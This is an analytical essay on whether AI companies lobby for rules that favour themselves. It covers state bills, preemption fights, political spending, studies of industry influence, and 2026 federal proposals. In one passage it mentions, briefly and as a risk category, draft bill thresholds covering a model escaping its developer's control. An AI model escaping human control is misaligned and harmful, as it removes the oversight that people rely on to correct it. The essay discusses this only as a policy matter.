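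Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature voted. OpenAI opposed it and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Joining either is voluntary, so California would have accepted other commitments in place of its own requirements. OpenAI's request is the closest match to Leahy's account among the American cases. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after it had passed the legislature. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

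New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, initially went further. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Much of the opposition came from trade associations. The Future of Life Institute records that Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, both of which represent Google and Meta, lobbied against the bill and asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. The AI Alliance, to which Meta belongs, also objected.

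An association's letter is weaker evidence of any one member's position than a letter from the member itself. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that large corporations may have more say than small ones in an association's decisions. A company can therefore oppose a bill through an association while saying little in its own name.

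Anthropic did not support every binding rule either. Jack Clark, who leads its policy work, criticised the RAISE Act in 2025. Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to cut the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and bring the text closer to SB 53.

### Attempts to preempt state laws

A federal law that overrode state rules (preemption) would let companies escape many of them at once. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

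OpenAI, Google and Meta supported preemption that year, according to the Future of Life Institute. They argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Google also asked for a light federal framework. In a March submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the industry and the federal government, and relief from state bills. Anthropic, by contrast, lobbied against the ten-year ban, and Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that states should be able to set standards for transparency and safety.

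The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect the following month.

A company with customers in every state could sensibly prefer one strict national law to fifty different state laws, so wanting a national law doesn't show that it opposes regulation. Its willingness to give up state laws before Congress has passed anything comparable matters more. In 2025, when no such federal law was close to passing, OpenAI and Meta were willing to support preemption of state laws, and Anthropic was not.

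### Political spending

The companies and their executives also spend on elections, often through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour light national rules. The first candidate it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Brockman gives as an individual, so his donations are evidence about OpenAI's leadership but not a statement of company policy.

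Meta has set up its own super PACs for state elections, including Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and promised each tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards on AI.

An industry total would combine these sums, although they pay for opposite policies. Lobbying figures are just as hard to interpret, because American disclosure reports list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took, and a single sum can cover chip exports, copyright, data centres and government contracts. *Byte by byte* reports that the technology sector's budget for lobbying the EU rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, but the sector lobbies on much besides AI. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists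 working on AI in the United States grew by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. Companies evidently had far more access than their critics. The companies' letters, proposed amendments and formal positions on particular bills show more clearly what they asked for.

### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues looked for patterns across the field instead of following one bill. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, before the fight over SB 1047. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with European experts. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

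The interviewees most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence (15 of 17 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9). As examples of agenda-setting, some cited Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House in 2023. One said that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, the process Leahy described. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

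Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought building barriers to entry was not yet a goal, because developers still had to make their products commercially successful. Another said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs billions of dollars, since few newcomers could afford one anyway. But a former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that competitors would have to match them.

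Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. The sample was small and not random, and the questions covered only harmful influence in the United States. The counts therefore show which channels these experts considered important, but not how often companies succeed through them.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings and officials moving into industry jobs, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers in the field had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The team found 249 instances, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second.

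The count of 249 includes exaggerating what a product can do and disregarding existing laws such as copyright, so it does not mean that industry bent regulation 249 times. Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their choice of articles also made a large difference. They identified lobbying in 40 per cent of the articles that researchers had collected but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. Labelling the articles also took considerable judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35, before settling their differences by discussion.

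The arguments recorded in the study are more relevant to the dispute between Ng and Leahy. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Birhane and colleagues identify 11 recurring arguments, and extinction is not among them, even though the Reuters sample begins in October 2023, the month Ng and LeCun made their accusations. This may be partly because the team was looking for arguments that excuse capture and mostly had weak regulation in mind, so it could have missed a company that used fear of extinction to ask for stricter rules.

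## Evidence that AI companies seek rules that favour them

The best evidence for Ng and LeCun's claim is that OpenAI publicly asked for licensing. On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing that year. Licences are the standard tool for keeping competitors out, and OpenAI was the market leader when it asked for them.

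Altman anticipated the objection, telling the senators that he did not want to slow down startups or open source. The following week, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave a good reply to this in a 2024 opinion article, arguing that large companies can support open innovation in public because they know the requirements will begin once an open model becomes "a competitive threat". An exemption based on capability does end at about the point where the exempt model could take customers from the leaders. But a regulator who cared only about safety would set the threshold in the same place, because danger and commercial value both rise with capability. Where the threshold sits is therefore weak evidence of why a company wants it.

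Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more revealing in a March 2023 interview that Mollman quotes. He said that releasing powerful models openly was unwise, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition for keeping OpenAI's own models closed. He was explaining his company's choice, not proposing a law for others, but his remark shows that OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike open models two months before Altman called for licensing.

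OpenAI later dropped its request for licensing. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The reversal came just as open-weight competition became serious, four months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best. An accuser could answer that an American licence would not have stopped a Chinese company.

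Critics also saw the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, as a club of incumbents. It shares safety research and advises governments on good practice. It cannot keep anyone out of the market, and Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models, joined in 2024. Its influence on standards matters more, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they apply "industry-consensus best practices", which the Forum's members are well placed to write. A bill that the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced in July 2026 covers agreements made through the Forum. It follows a cybersecurity law that protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about threats.

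### Compliance costs and exemptions

If the invented duty cost every developer $5 million, this time every year, it would take half the revenue of a startup earning $10 million but only about 0.007 per cent of the revenue of a firm earning $68 billion. If the law exempted developers that earn less than $500 million, the startup would pay nothing, and a firm just above the threshold would pay 1 per cent of its revenue. That is still about 136 times the share that the $68 billion firm would pay, but it would rarely decide whether a company survives.

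Legislators have used exemptions like this repeatedly. SB 1047 set thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million for training a model, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million for modifying one. SB 53 also starts at 10^26 FLOP, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, applied to developers that invest substantially in AI research and development. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes a supporter who said this would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

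These exemptions protect open-weight developers less reliably than startups. In 2024 the compute threshold did protect these developers. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well under half the SB 1047 limit. But the limit was fixed and models were growing. Once an open-weight model crossed it, the original developer would have stayed responsible for versions that other people modified cheaply. A startup using that model would have been exempt, but it could have lost access to the next one if the developer decided that releasing it was too risky. Ng's argument is strongest here, because the rule would harm a startup that it exempts.

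Later state bills mostly avoid the problem. SB 53 requires developers to publish information and report incidents. A company can do both whether or not it releases its model's weights, although if it releases them, it will learn less about incidents on other people's computers. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contained SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

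CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Such laws require little extra work from the leading companies, which have already hired the staff and written the documents, while trailing companies above the threshold must catch up. This gives the leaders an advantage, but a much smaller one than Ng feared they would get from licensing.

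### The accusation since 2025

In late 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude for a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, had already accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

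The attack involved a closed model, so it gave no direct reason to restrict open ones. But Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts, whereas a developer can't cut off someone who runs an open model on their own machine. A legislator worried about cyberattacks might well conclude that open models are riskier, and LeCun had reason to expect this. That doesn't show that Anthropic published its findings to get open models restricted.

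By July 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies had all published proposals for regulating the most capable models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". That month more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, also asked the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

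In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that the major companies slow down together and let outside evaluators into their offices to check. He wanted Congress to require transparency and audits, and the government to help the companies talk without breaking antitrust law. Within a day, Altman committed OpenAI to giving evaluators the same access. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

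The columnist Erick Erickson sided with Sacks in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He pointed out that Amodei's essay called for audits, which are a fixed cost, but didn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does. Erickson thought Meta had the most to lose of any competitor, because its open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones and would catch up unless Washington intervened.

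The cartel argument depends on who has to slow down. If only the leading companies slow down, their rivals catch up and the leaders lose money. A law that slows everyone lets the leaders keep their position, so a company hoping to profit from a slowdown would need the government to impose it on its rivals. A company that feared a catastrophe would also need such a law, because a slowdown that rivals ignore does little for safety.

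Both opponents and supporters of regulation were suspicious of the companies. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, called big business "the father of the regulations". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but did not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

The three executives wanted different regulators. Amodei compared his proposed regulator to the agency that oversees American aviation, Hassabis to the body through which stockbrokers regulate one another, and Altman to the international agency that inspects nuclear sites. The table also lists what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for later in the year.

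| Company | Request | Would it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July: a federal agency that can block a release immediately. October: a draft bill under which the government needs a court order | Yes, though much less tightly under the draft |
| Google DeepMind | July: a standards body that industry funds and the federal government oversees | Not at first, because reviews before release would start as voluntary |
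| OpenAI | July: a US-led international forum that certifies companies and countries. September: mandatory national rules | Yes, if Congress passes the September rules |

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules, the clearest change from its earlier lobbying. The request included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later, OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal requirement that third parties assess developers.

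How much such rules would restrict OpenAI depends on details nobody has settled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Whoever writes those methods will decide how strict the law is, and AI companies employ many of the people who could write them.

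OpenAI was also the company most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Semafor's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026). Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. The senators' draft did contain a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

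Another likely motive is missing from both Ng's theory and Leahy's. That summer the Trump administration had blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models and intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without a law written for the purpose. Companies already subject to such intervention may want a statute because it would limit what officials can do.

Anthropic's draft bill fits this motive well. *Politico* published the confidential text in October, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026).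 The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, whereas in July Amodei had wanted an agency that could act at once. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would owe the department no deference and would have to consider the harm to the developer.

The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to price out its rivals. It let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. Cheap audits would reduce the fixed cost that is supposed to protect incumbents. The draft looks more like what Leahy would expect, although it would still have legally required audits.

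Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, that a court could act quickly in an emergency, and that the thresholds came from California law. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, so the figures alone do not make Anthropic's version weaker. Cimino also promised to revise the wording that overrode state laws. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards.

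### The bills before Congress and Leahy's position

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, require models to meet government standards and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

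In September, OpenAI supported parts of the earlier FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state laws such as SB 53. If OpenAI withdraws that support now that stronger state laws would survive, avoiding those laws was probably a large part of the bill's appeal. The companies' positions on the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills were not yet clear in early December. OpenAI's position on MONITOR would be especially informative, because the bill resembles the licensing that Altman requested in 2023 and rejected in 2025.

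Leahy and ControlAI do not appear to have responded publicly to the executives' proposals or to these bills. Their existing demands go further than any of these measures, since they want countries to prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, as it would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and an official could choose never to set a limit.

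Leahy's 2023 complaint about voluntary rules has become common in Washington. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute, asked senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise".

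### The accusers' interests

The people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have commercial interests too. LeCun worked for Meta when he made the charge in 2023, and Meta stood to lose from restrictions on open-weight models. He kept making it as he prepared to leave, which suggests that he was not merely repeating his employer's position. But he left to found his own AI company, which also benefits if governments do not restrict research.

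Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that build on open models, and led a large investment in Mistral in 2023. In its opinion article, the firm disclosed that it had put billions of dollars into companies that sell to the Pentagon, and complained that a federal board on AI safety had no startups among its 22 members. It has also owned shares in OpenAI, so not every rule that favoured the largest developers would hurt it.

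Ng's interests match his argument less closely. His AI Fund starts companies that build AI applications, and these companies benefit from free models. But he wants governments to regulate applications instead of models, so the rules would apply to businesses like his own. He has also been on the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, since 2024.

An accusation of capture can protect an industry from regulation. Almost any safety rule costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one, so an opponent can make the accusation against food inspections or aircraft certification as easily as against AI audits. The accusation is useful only if it identifies which provision would exclude which competitors. Erickson comes close by naming audits and Meta, but Meta can easily afford an audit. A duty to withdraw a model after people have downloaded it would threaten Meta much more, but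 in his essay Amodei asked Congress for transparency and audits.
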